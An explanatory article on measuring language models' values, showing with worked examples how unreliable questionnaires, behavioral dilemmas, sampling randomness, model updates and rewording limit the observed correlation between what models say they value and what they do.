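# How measurement noise limits the agreement between what AI models say they value and what they do

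## What is compared, and how noise caps the agreement

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer questions about their own values. Researchers ask them many such questions, often from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and some then check whether the models act on their answers. Many of these checks find a mismatch. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists this mismatch among the threats to such research. For example, a model may score high on conscientiousness in a questionnaire but show no sign of it in how it completes tasks.

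When a model's conduct doesn't match its stated values, its account of itself may be wrong, but noise in either measurement can also produce a mismatch. A model's answer can change when someone repeats or rewords the question, and its conduct changes from one situation to the next. Even models whose conduct followed their stated values perfectly would therefore look inconsistent in the data, and noisier measurements would make them look more so. Psychologists worked out how to calculate this effect between 1904 and 1910. Without that calculation, a reported correlation is hard to interpret. A correlation of .40 between stated values and conduct is poor if noise limits the correlation to .95, but quite good if the limit is .50.

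Here, a "value" is a systematic pattern in a model's outputs. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat psychological attributes of models this way in *Large language model psychometrics* and make no claim about any inner state. This definition is enough for the arithmetic, which concerns only how closely two sets of scores agree.

### Twenty-five models and one value

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language models are as honest as they claim to be. She gives 25 models a questionnaire of twenty statements, such as "I would tell a user that their business plan has a serious flaw". Each model rates every statement from 1 (does not describe me) to 5 (describes me well). The average of its twenty ratings is its *stated measure* of honesty. A stated measure is a score for a value, based on what the model says about itself.

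Then she gives each model ten dilemmas in which a lie would be convenient. In one, the model works as a shop assistant and a customer asks whether the cheaper product would do just as well. In another, a manager tells it to report that a safety test was passed when the log shows a failure. Human raters score each response for honesty, and the average over the ten dilemmas is the model's *enacted measure*, a score for the same value based on what the model does.

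She now has 25 pairs of numbers, which she can plot as points with stated honesty on the horizontal axis and enacted honesty on the vertical axis. The usual score for summarizing their agreement is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they show no linear trend, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. Other agreement scores, such as the share of cases in which a model's actions match its statements, behave differently. For example, correlation ignores the overall level, so *r* would still be 1 if every model acted exactly one point less honestly than it claimed.

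The example is invented, but it closely resembles a published study. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 300 questionnaire items to 25 models from 17 developers, thirty times each. The items covered five traits on which language models plausibly differ, such as how wordy they are or how readily they refuse a request, but not honesty. To measure behavior, he sent each model twenty everyday prompts, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 from the 2,500 replies. Across the 25 models, the correlation between self-description and human rating averaged .09 over the five traits.

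That may well be a complete failure of self-report, but we can't tell without knowing how high the correlation could have been.

### What one point on the plot stands for

In the honesty example each point is a model, but points can represent other things. The *unit of comparison* is the kind of thing agreement is calculated across, and there are four common choices.

| Unit | One point on the plot | What a high correlation means |
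|---|---|---|
| Models | One model's stated and enacted honesty | Models that claim more honesty than other models also act more honestly than they do |
| Values within one model | One value (honesty, kindness, obedience and so on), with both scores from the same model | The values that the model rates highest are the ones that prevail in its conduct |
| Scenarios | One dilemma, with the model's forecast of its own choice and the choice it made | The model's forecasts pick out the situations in which it will be honest |
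| Conditions | One setting of the same model, such as a particular system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) | When a change of setting raises the honesty the model claims, it raises honest conduct too |

The answers can easily differ. If all 25 models rate honesty far above humour, and all of them choose honesty whenever a joke would require a falsehood, then words and deeds agree well in each model when values are the unit. With models as the unit, the same data could give a correlation of zero, because the small differences in how highly the models rate honesty might be unrelated to the small differences in how honestly they act. Both results can be correct because the two correlations measure different things, so the question "do language models act on their stated values?" is too loose to have one answer.

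*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares each model's scores across conditions. The study ran 11 models under 27 combinations of temperature (how random the choice of each word is), random seed and system prompt, with two opposed versions of the policy in question, so each model supplied about 54 pairs of scores per task. One of the four tasks concerned honesty, measured by how well a model's expressed confidence held up over two stages. Within a model, the attitude it reported and its later behavior correlated at .67 on average. Some results were far from this average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the honesty correlation was −.73, meaning that the model tended to behave less honestly under the settings where it professed more honesty.

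That .67 and Contreras's .09 could both be correct. A correlation across settings of a single model doesn't show which of two models is more honest. The studies also measured different traits, and in the runs that gave .67, the questionnaire and the model's answers were still in the conversation when the task began, which is about the most favorable arrangement possible for agreement.

The choice of unit also determines how much the noise matters, because a questionnaire's reliability depends on the set of units it measures.

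### Score, true score and error

Classical test theory, the body of measurement theory that grew out of the work of the British psychologist Charles Spearman, starts from one equation:

> observed score = true score + error

A model's true score is the average it would get over endlessly repeated measurements, and the error is the difference between a single measurement and that average. If a model scores 4.1, 3.7, 4.0 and 3.8 on four runs of a questionnaire and its long-run average would be 3.9, then its true score is 3.9 and the errors are +0.2, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.1.

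The term "true score" can mislead. In *Reliability from α to ω*, a tutorial for psychologists, Revelle and Condon warn that a true score is only an expected value and shouldn't be mistaken for the truth about a person. The warning applies with some force to language models. A model that overstates its honesty by the same amount every time has a high true score on the stated measure and hardly any error. Constant overstatement isn't noise in this sense, and the enacted measure is needed because repeating the questionnaire will never expose it.

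The definition also depends on what counts as a repetition. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, apply the same equation to measurements of machine-learning models. They advise deciding before the analysis which features of the set-up are accidents to average over and which change the question. A researcher who treats an item's exact wording as an accident is defining a different true score from one who treats it as part of the item.

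Now take all 25 models at once. Their observed scores differ, partly because the models differ and partly because of error. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and since error averages out to zero for every model, the two variances simply add up. *Reliability* is the part that belongs to the models:

> reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

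Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between models are all noise, to 1, where they would all reappear on a second measurement. If the questionnaire in the example has a true variance of 1 and an error variance of .25, its reliability is 1 ÷ 1.25, or .80. If the dilemmas also have a true variance of 1 but an error variance of 1.5, their reliability is 1 ÷ 2.5, or .40. Their error variance is larger because a model's conduct depends a good deal on which ten dilemmas it is given.

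True scores can't be observed, but reliability can still be computed by measuring all 25 models twice. If the two measurements are independent, they share only the true scores, so their covariance (the extent to which they rise and fall together) is the true variance. Dividing it by the total variance gives the reliability, which is therefore the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. In a 1904 footnote, reprinted in Del Giudice's *Disattenuation magic* (2024), Spearman recommended the correlation between two series of observations as a measure of their accuracy. Contreras used a similar method for his enacted measure. He split each model's human ratings randomly into halves, correlated the halves across the 25 models, and adjusted for the halved number of ratings. The reliabilities ranged from .31 to .62, depending on the trait. His questionnaire scores were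 much more reliable, at .93 or above.

These ratings of conduct were a much noisier measure of differences between models than what the models said about their values. That may surprise anyone who considers conduct more reliable evidence than talk.

Li and Ni used a different unit, the test question. They looked at how hard each question in a benchmark (a standard test set) was for a given model. A single version of the prompt measured this poorly, with a reliability of at most .65 for every model they tried. That figure applies to ranking questions by difficulty. The same benchmark could rank models very reliably, because errors on single questions largely cancel in a model's total score, or very unreliably, if the models are all about equally good. A reliability figure therefore means very little unless the unit is stated.

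### Deriving the ceiling

Call the stated score X and the enacted score Y. Each is a true score plus an error:

> X = T<sub>X</sub> + e<sub>X</sub>  and  Y = T<sub>Y</sub> + e<sub>Y</sub>

The correlation between X and Y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). Noise limits the correlation because it affects the covariance and the standard deviations differently.

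Start with the top. Multiplying out the two sums gives four covariances:

> Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T<sub>X</sub>, T<sub>Y</sub>) + Cov(T<sub>X</sub>, e<sub>Y</sub>) + Cov(e<sub>X</sub>, T<sub>Y</sub>) + Cov(e<sub>X</sub>, e<sub>Y</sub>)

The two middle terms are zero because error averages to zero for every model, whatever its true scores are. The last term is zero if the errors of the two measures are independent, so that a model that scored too high on the questionnaire by luck is no more likely than any other to score too high on the dilemmas. Only Cov(T<sub>X</sub>, T<sub>Y</sub>) remains, so on average noise does not change the covariance.

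Measurement noise increases the denominator of the correlation, because the standard deviations of X and Y both include error variance as well as true variance. The numerator, the covariance of X and Y, doesn't change, so the correlation shrinks.

By how much? The definition of a correlation also holds for the true scores, so their covariance equals the true correlation times the two true standard deviations. Put that on top:

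> r<sub>observed</sub> = r<sub>true</sub> × [SD(T<sub>X</sub>) ÷ SD(X)] × [SD(T<sub>Y</sub>) ÷ SD(Y)]

Each bracket is a true standard deviation over a total one. Reliability is true variance over total variance, so each bracket is the square root of a reliability:

> r<sub>observed</sub> = r<sub>true</sub> × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Psychometricians call this shrinking *attenuation*. If the true correlation is 1, its highest possible value, the right-hand side becomes the *reliability ceiling*, the correlation to expect between two noisy measures when the things they measure agree perfectly.

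For the honesty example, the ceiling is √(.80 × .40) = √.32, or .57. The variances give the same answer. If stated and enacted true scores agree perfectly and both have a variance of 1, their covariance is 1. The total variances are 1.25 and 2.5, so the observed correlation is 1 ÷ √(1.25 × 2.5), or .57.

So the researcher should expect a correlation of .57 even if each model's true level of honest conduct follows exactly from its true level of professed honesty. In that case, what models say accounts for all of the real differences in what they do, and the rest is noise. But many readers would call .57 middling. Someone who squares it to find the share of variance explained, as many textbooks recommend, would conclude that what models say accounts for only about a third of the differences in what they do, without realising that the other two thirds are noise. If the true correlation were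 .50, the researcher should expect .28, which many readers would take for almost no relationship.

The less reliable measure lowers the ceiling most. A questionnaire with no error would raise the ceiling only from .57 to .63, the square root of the dilemmas' reliability of .40. Raising the dilemmas' reliability to .80, the same as the questionnaire's, would raise the ceiling to .80. In Contreras's study, the questionnaire is already so reliable that the ceilings, which he puts between .55 and .78, are close to the square roots of the behavior reliabilities.

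Accounting for this ceiling changes how his results look, but more for some traits than for others. Guardedness (how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses) had the most reliable ratings of conduct, at .62, and so the highest ceiling, but its observed correlation was −.14. Noise of this kind doesn't turn a strong positive relation into a slightly negative one. For verbosity, the observed correlation of .40 was 71% of its ceiling, because the ratings of conduct had a reliability of only .31. But with only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from −.18 to .70.

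### Where the formula came from

Spearman published the relation in 1904, without proof and in reverse form, as a formula for recovering the true correlation from the observed one. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* describes the dispute that followed. Karl Pearson, the leading statistician of the day, had found a correlation of about .5 between brothers in both mental and physical traits. Spearman used reliability estimates from his own work to argue that the figure for mental ability was nearer .8. Pearson was furious and replied in print that the formula was plainly wrong, since it could return correlations greater than one, and that Spearman should prove his formulas before using them to correct other people's results.

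Spearman produced a proof in 1907, but textbooks now use a simpler derivation by the statistician George Udny Yule, which Spearman (1910) credited with putting the formula's validity beyond dispute. Yule's version also made explicit an assumption that Spearman's had passed over, that the errors are independent of one another. His textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, states the assumption in a single line (of the two true values and the two errors, only the true values correlate) and adds that more observations alone will not close the gap between the observed and the true correlation. In the example, testing 250 models instead of 25 would give a more precise estimate of the attenuated correlation but leave the ceiling at .57.

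### Averaging over repetitions

What does raise the ceiling is measuring each model more thoroughly. When a researcher averages *k* repetitions of a measurement, the true score is the same in every one of them and survives intact. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so the error variance of the average is the original error variance divided by *k*. Putting that into the definition of reliability, and tidying up, gives

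> reliability of the average = k × reliability of one ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Spearman and William Brown, another British psychologist, published it in adjacent articles in a 1910 issue of *The British Journal of Psychology*, and Traub thinks they reached it independently. Brown (1910) gave groups of people tasks such as bisecting printed lines and memorizing nonsense syllables, where any single trial is an unreliable measure of ability. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a later handbook on choosing workers by tests, describes "Brown's formula" as a common but mistaken name for it.

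For two repetitions the formula reduces to 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), so a reliability of .50 becomes .67 when the test doubles in length. In the honesty example the enacted measure has a reliability of .40 with ten dilemmas. If further dilemmas are as good as the first ten, the ceiling climbs like this:

| Dilemmas per model | Reliability of the enacted measure | Ceiling, with the questionnaire at .80 |
|---|---|---|
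| 1 | .06 | .22 |
| 10 | .40 | .57 |
| 20 | .57 | .68 |
| 40 | .73 | .76 |
| 60 | .80 | .80 |
| 100 | .87 | .83 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .89 |

As the top row shows, a researcher who tests each model's honesty in one dilemma, however vivid, should expect a correlation of no more than .22 with the questionnaire, even if the models' behavior matches their stated values exactly. The gains from adding dilemmas shrink quickly. Going from ten to twenty raises the ceiling by .11, while going from sixty to a hundred raises it by .03. Adding dilemmas can't raise the ceiling above .89, because the questionnaire is also noisy.

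The reliability used in the formula must be for scores with the same amount of averaging as those in the correlation. Li and Ni state this rule explicitly, but it is easy to break. A researcher who estimates reliability from single dilemmas and then correlates ten-dilemma averages would put the ceiling at .22 when it is really .57. The choice of what to repeat also matters, because running one dilemma a hundred times averages away the randomness in the model's replies to that dilemma but not the effect of whatever is peculiar about the dilemma itself.

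Spearman's critics objected that a second test may not measure quite what the first one did, because by then the person has had practice or grown tired. This objection has less force for language models, since a model that gets each question in a fresh conversation, as Contreras's models did, carries nothing over from the last one. Repeating the test is also easy, at least for questionnaires, so there is little excuse for not reporting the results.

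### When the models are much alike

Reliability is the true variance between models divided by the total variance, which also includes error, so it falls when models differ less, even if the error stays the same. If the same questionnaire, with an error variance of .25, is given to 25 models whose true variance is .25 instead of 1, its reliability drops from .80 (1 ÷ 1.25) to .50 (.25 ÷ .50). Each model's score is as precise as before, but the models' true scores are closer together, so errors of the same size change their order more.

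The same happens on the enacted side. With an error variance of 1.5 and a true variance of .25, the dilemmas' reliability drops from .40 to .14, and the ceiling on the correlation drops from .57 to .27. Even if the underlying agreement were perfect, a study of 25 similar models could report a correlation of about .27, while a study of 25 varied models using identical tests could report about .57.

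Psychologists have long known from studies of people that a narrower range of scores lowers a correlation. Revelle and Condon cite a Scottish study in which the same participants took one ability test at age 11 and again at 80. The two sets of scores correlated at .66, but people who had scored low at 11 were less likely to return at 80, which narrowed the range. Correcting for this raised the correlation to .73. The employment handbook gives an example with a wider range, in which a test with a reliability of .50 in one group should reach .87 in a group whose scores have twice the standard deviation.

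For language models the narrow case is probably more common, at least on the stated side. Developers train their assistants towards much the same ideals, and hardly any model will describe itself as dishonest. Lin lists near-ceiling endorsement of socially desirable items as a separate problem, because it leaves little variation in the scores. If all 25 models rate themselves between 4.6 and 4.9 on honesty, their scores contain very little true variance, and even small errors can outweigh it.

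A test's reliability depends on the group being tested. A reliability figure from human respondents, or from a pool that mixes small old models with the newest large ones, is a poor guide to how well the same test separates a handful of leading systems. Using it will usually set the ceiling on agreement too high, so that ordinary noise looks like a real gap between what models say and what they do. Widening the pool can also raise the correlation itself. Adding a few models that were deliberately trained to lie and that admit to it would widen the spread of scores on both measures and raise *r* without making it any easier to tell ordinary models apart.

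The spread matters just as much with the other units. Kocielnik and colleagues deliberately spread out their conditions by including opposing policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. If they had varied only the random seed, the true differences between conditions and the reliability might both have been close to zero.

### Results above the ceiling

The ceiling is the correlation to expect when true agreement is perfect, but a particular sample can land above or below it by chance. If true agreement were perfect and the ceiling were .57, the standard approximation for bell-shaped scores puts 95% of studies with 25 models between about .22 and .79, and close to half of them would exceed the ceiling. So neither an observed .65 proves that the reliabilities are wrong, nor an observed .30 that the models' behavior departs from their stated values. With 250 models, the range would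 narrow to between .48 and .64, still centered near .57. Spearman gave the same explanation when Pearson complained about correlations greater than one. He said sampling error could produce them and advised setting them to one when it did.

The derivation also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. An error that affects both measures can push the correlation above the ceiling, however large the sample. This could happen if, for example, some of the models received the same unusual system prompt before both the questionnaire and the dilemmas.

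## Variation between repeated runs

The simplest way to find the error in a measurement is to repeat the measurement exactly. A model often gives different answers when a researcher sends it the same prompt several times under the same settings. *Test-retest reliability* is reliability across such repetitions.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Software converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the top-scoring token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, where z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token *i* and T is the temperature:

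> P(i) = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> ÷ (the sum of e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup> over all tokens j)

Suppose a model is rating its own honesty, and the only likely answers are "4", with a logit of 2, and "5", with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, it answers "4" in 73% of runs. This rises to 88% at 0.5 and over 99% at 0.2, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Lowering the temperature makes the answer steadier, but it also moves the average rating from 4.27 toward 4.00. Averaging many runs at a temperature of 1 would reduce the noise and leave the expected rating at 4.27.

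When a rating is a single digit, researchers can sometimes calculate a model's expected rating from its token probabilities instead of sampling repeatedly. Token probabilities were available for seven of the 25 models that Contreras tested, and the expected ratings he calculated from them had a mean correlation of .999 with the averages over thirty runs.

### What remains at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), the same prompt often produces different texts. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

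Rounding causes this variation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server's calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, yet a user still gets varying results because each request lands in a different batch. When the Thinking Machines researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate test job.

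These rounding differences are tiny, so they can change the chosen token only when the top two scores are close (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a case. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another run with different hardware settings, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer can differ too.

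How often repeated runs produce different text is less clear. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt in five batch arrangements. One arrangement produced different text from token 58 onward, which shows that divergence is possible but not how common it is. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with each model always choosing the most likely next token. On a competition mathematics test, the accuracy of one reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers) had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with 1.71 points for an ordinary model of similar size. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of this variation.

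The contrast between the two models suggests that greedy decoding leaves more noise in measures of what a model does than in measures of what it says it values. A questionnaire rating is one token, while a reply to a dilemma may run to hundreds, and at any of them the top two candidates could be almost equally likely. But this is an inference from mathematics problems, and none of these studies measured values.

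*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding errors shift the token probabilities even when the chosen token stays the same, so they could also affect answers sampled at higher temperatures. Chauvin and colleagues consider this effect far smaller than the randomness of sampling.

### Unannounced updates

Sometimes the answers change because the provider has changed the model. To see how often this happens, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months in 2025 to 189 endpoints, each a model as served by a particular provider. They recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply and flagged a change only when these shifted far beyond the endpoint's usual fluctuation.

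The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When asked about the changes, two providers didn't reply and two declined to share details, although one of these said that it made changes regularly.

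If that rate is typical, researchers who query 25 endpoints for a month should expect about two changes (25 × .86 ÷ 12 = 1.8), or fewer if most of the models are closed.

Unlike sampling noise, the effect of a model update can't be averaged out, because it shifts every later run in the same direction. Suppose a researcher gives the questionnaire in March and the dilemmas in May, and a provider updates one of the models in April. Each measure could have excellent test-retest reliability within its own month, yet the two would describe different versions of that model. Collecting both measures over the same few days is an easy precaution. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends recording the exact model version and the date of each query. Updates also affect published results. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the system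 a provider now serves may not be the one its documents describe.

### Collecting the runs

Repeated runs reveal the error only if they are independent. If a researcher asks the same question twice in one conversation, the model's input includes its first answer, which it may copy. Lin therefore advises running the whole questionnaire in separate sessions, through a programming interface rather than a chat website, where a memory feature or stored instructions could carry over. Researchers may also want to check that no software between them and the model saves replies and returns them when the same prompt comes in again, because saved replies would make any questionnaire look perfectly reliable.

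Human participants in *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) took personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, and their scores correlated between .72 and .93, depending on the scale. Memory of their first answers may have raised those correlations, and real change over the two weeks may have lowered them. Neither effect applies to a model that answers twice in one afternoon in fresh conversations, so the human range isn't a good standard for models.

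Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary. Another option is to continue until the 95% confidence interval for a model's average score is narrow enough, say ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 from run to run, this takes about 25 runs, since 1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √25 is just under 0.2. An interval of ±0.2 may still be too wide to separate models that all rate themselves between 4.6 and 4.9.

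### The intraclass correlation

To judge whether the runs distinguish the models, the researcher has to compare the variation between models with the variation between runs of the same model. The *intraclass correlation* makes this comparison. In the following invented example, three models each take the honesty questionnaire four times.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
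| A | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| B | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The calculation starts with the variation within each row. Model A's scores differ from its average by 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and the squares add up to .10. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of .033. The other two rows happen to give the same figure, so the average over the three models, the *within-model mean square*, is also .033. It estimates the error variance of a single run.

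Next comes the variation between the averages. The variance of 3.9, 4.3 and 4.1 is .04, but this overstates the true differences between models, because an average of four runs still contains a quarter of the error variance. Multiplying by the number of runs gives the *between-model mean square*, 4 × .04 = .16, which is an estimate of four times the true variance plus one error variance. Subtracting the within-model mean square leaves four times the true variance. For *k* runs, this leads to

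> reliability of one run = (between − within) ÷ [between + (k − 1) × within]

Here it is (.16 − .033) ÷ (.16 + 3 × .033), or .49. The average of all four runs is more reliable:

> reliability of the average of k runs = (between − within) ÷ between

This gives .79, which matches the Spearman–Brown result for four runs with a single-run reliability of .49. If the researcher pilots the questionnaire with four runs but averages ten in the main study, then by the same formula the reliability to use for the ceiling is 10 × .49 ÷ (1 + 9 × .49), or about .91. Three models are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for 25.

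This form of the intraclass correlation also counts a shift in the overall level between two runs as error, which an ordinary correlation does not. There is no reason to expect such a shift between fresh conversations on the same day, so finding one is a hint that something else has changed.

*Elder-Sim* (2026), which used language models to simulate elderly people, applied conventional labels to this statistic: "excellent" from .90, "good" from .75, "moderate" from .50 and "poor" below that. On this scale, the reliability of the invented data is poor for one run and good for the average of four, so a published figure is hard to use without knowing how many runs it applies to. Even two "good" measures with reliabilities of .75 can't be expected to correlate above .75.

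### When the answer is yes or no

Many studies of model behavior score each reply as 1 or 0, for example as honest or not. Single runs scored this way are very noisy, even when the models really differ.

Suppose 25 models face the shop assistant's dilemma about the cheaper product. Their chances of giving the honest answer average .80, with a standard deviation of .15, so one model might be honest in 65% of runs and another in 95%. The true variance between models is .15², or .0225.

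The total variance of one run follows from the average alone. For a score that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the variance is *p* × (1 − *p*), which here is .80 × .20 = .16. The rest, .16 − .0225 = .1375, is error. One run therefore has a reliability of .0225 ÷ .16, or .14. Averaging more runs shrinks only the error:

| Runs per model | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .1375 | .0225 ÷ .1600 = .14 |
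| 10 | .0138 | .0225 ÷ .0363 = .62 |
| 20 | .0069 | .0225 ÷ .0294 = .77 |
| 100 | .0014 | .0225 ÷ .0239 = .94 |

If a study runs the dilemma once per model and finds no relation between the models' behavior and their questionnaire answers, that is very weak evidence that no relation exists. Twenty runs per model would give a reasonable measure of how honest each model is in this shop scenario.

For more similar models, with a standard deviation of .05 instead of .15, even twenty runs would have a reliability of just .24.

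### Separating run noise from question noise

The split of .16 into .0225 and .1375 is an example of the law of total variance, which says that total variance is the variance of the averages plus the average of the variances. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same law to the questions in a test:

> total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance is how much a model's score on a fixed question varies from run to run, averaged over the questions. Data variance is how much the model's expected score differs from one question to another. Running each question more times reduces the effect of prediction variance on the final score, but not the effect of data variance.

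Wang compared pairs of models at temperatures between 0.7 and 1 and typically found more prediction noise, which comes from variation between runs, than data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, where each mathematics problem was run about 1,000 times, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half that from the runs. Asking each question several times and averaging the results would therefore have made such comparisons considerably more precise.

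Researchers often estimate run noise by running the whole test a few times and measuring how much the total score varies. Wang also shows that calculating the variance for each question and then averaging gives a much more precise estimate from the same runs. In an example with 100 yes/no questions and five runs, the usual estimate was about 500 times as variable as the per-question one. The per-question method works only if the random errors on different questions are independent, which is another reason to ask each question in a fresh conversation.

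In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in open-ended answers comes from run noise. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt made up 10.6% of the variance in the ideas' originality and 33.7% of the variance in their number.

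Those shares are fractions of a total that includes the variance between prompts, so they don't convert directly into a reliability. With one fixed prompt, the reproducible part is the variance between models plus the variance from models responding differently to particular prompts. On that basis, a single run would rank the 12 models with a reliability of about .83 for originality and .65 for the number of ideas, even though both are scored from the same replies.

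Neither study tested values. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, and the plastic bottles in the other study involve no moral conflict. The same methods can be applied to values, but the amount of variation may differ. A dilemma between honesty and kindness might produce more variation between runs than either study found, or less if training has firmly established how the model responds.

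Repeated runs also provide a baseline for judging other changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed meaningless text in front of test questions to see how far each question's accuracy moved. Accuracy would move somewhat even if the text had no effect, since two batches of twenty runs rarely agree exactly. They estimated this chance movement by resampling runs without the added text, and subtracted it. After the subtraction, accuracy on individual questions still changed by an average of up to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Overall accuracy usually changed little, because gains on some questions largely canceled out losses on others.

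Their study also shows what happens when two measures share the same errors. Questions on which a model was unsure seemed much more likely to move when the researchers calculated both uncertainty and movement from the same runs. When they used separate runs, the correlation was only .21.

### What high stability can hide

Setting the temperature to zero makes results steadier without removing the uncertainty that produced the variation. The within-model mean square drops to nearly zero and the test-retest reliability rises to nearly 1. Suppose two models answer the shop assistant's dilemma with a single word, and their chances of giving the honest word are .51 and .49. At temperature zero, the first is always honest and the second always lies, although their chances differ by only .02. A third model with a chance of .99 looks identical to the first.

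More runs can't correct this, since they all return the same answer. If a model is nearly tied between an honest and a dishonest answer and happens to give the honest one, it will keep doing so until a rounding difference or a small update changes the result. In Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a set of questions about computer code, prediction noise (variation between runs) was larger than data noise (variation between questions) at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same. For a single model with yes/no scores, an average that stays at .80 gives a total variance of .16 at any temperature, so any decrease in variance between runs must be matched by an equal increase between questions.

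Greedy decoding is still the right choice for studying a product that runs at temperature zero, because its users will get exactly those answers. For most other purposes, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several runs at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars.

Repeated runs also can't show whether scores are stable across wordings, since every run uses the same words. The models' scores on Contreras's questionnaire were almost perfectly stable from run to run, with correlations of at least .965. But Contreras also measured the same traits with a second kind of item, which described a scenario and offered four possible responses. The 25 models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

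## Variation between wordings and answer formats

A model can give the same rating every time it is asked a question, but a different one when someone rewords the question, reverses the scale or asks for a phrase instead of a number. *Paraphrase reliability* is the share of the differences between units that would reappear if the question were reworded without changing its meaning. Psychologists call this parallel-forms reliability because they estimate it by giving people two versions of a test.

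Early evidence on language models was fairly reassuring. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used 8,000 questions and found models relatively consistent across paraphrases, answer formats and translations, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) varied the topic of a simulated conversation instead of the wording, and found that some model families expressed much steadier values than others. Later studies, which compared the effect of wording with the differences researchers wanted to measure, had less reassuring results.

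### How far a change of format moves an answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied only whether the answer options were in ascending or descending order and whether the model had to give the option's number or its text. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who asks which country a model most resembles could therefore get a different answer by reversing the order of the options.

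The same study included a hiring task, in which models judged pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the rating scale from four points to five or six had small effects, at most 0.09. Asking the model to explain itself before rating had effects of up to 0.77 on one cultural dimension and almost none (0.015) on another. The figures come from different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable, but the answer format clearly affects models' choices as well as their self-descriptions.

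### Estimating paraphrase reliability

To measure paraphrase reliability, a researcher first writes several versions of each question. For example, "I would tell a user that their business plan has a serious flaw" could become "If a user's business plan had a serious flaw, I would point it out". Half of the versions can list the answer scale in reverse order. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, its scores will be too low on one half and too high on the other, and averaging them will cancel much of the bias.

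Next, someone has to check that the versions are equivalent. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from standard ability tests with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes. They counted a new version as equivalent if it kept the same correct answer and all the information needed to find it. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions altered in the four ways most likely to damage them, and it found only five failures, where a change had damaged a crucial expression such as "greater than".

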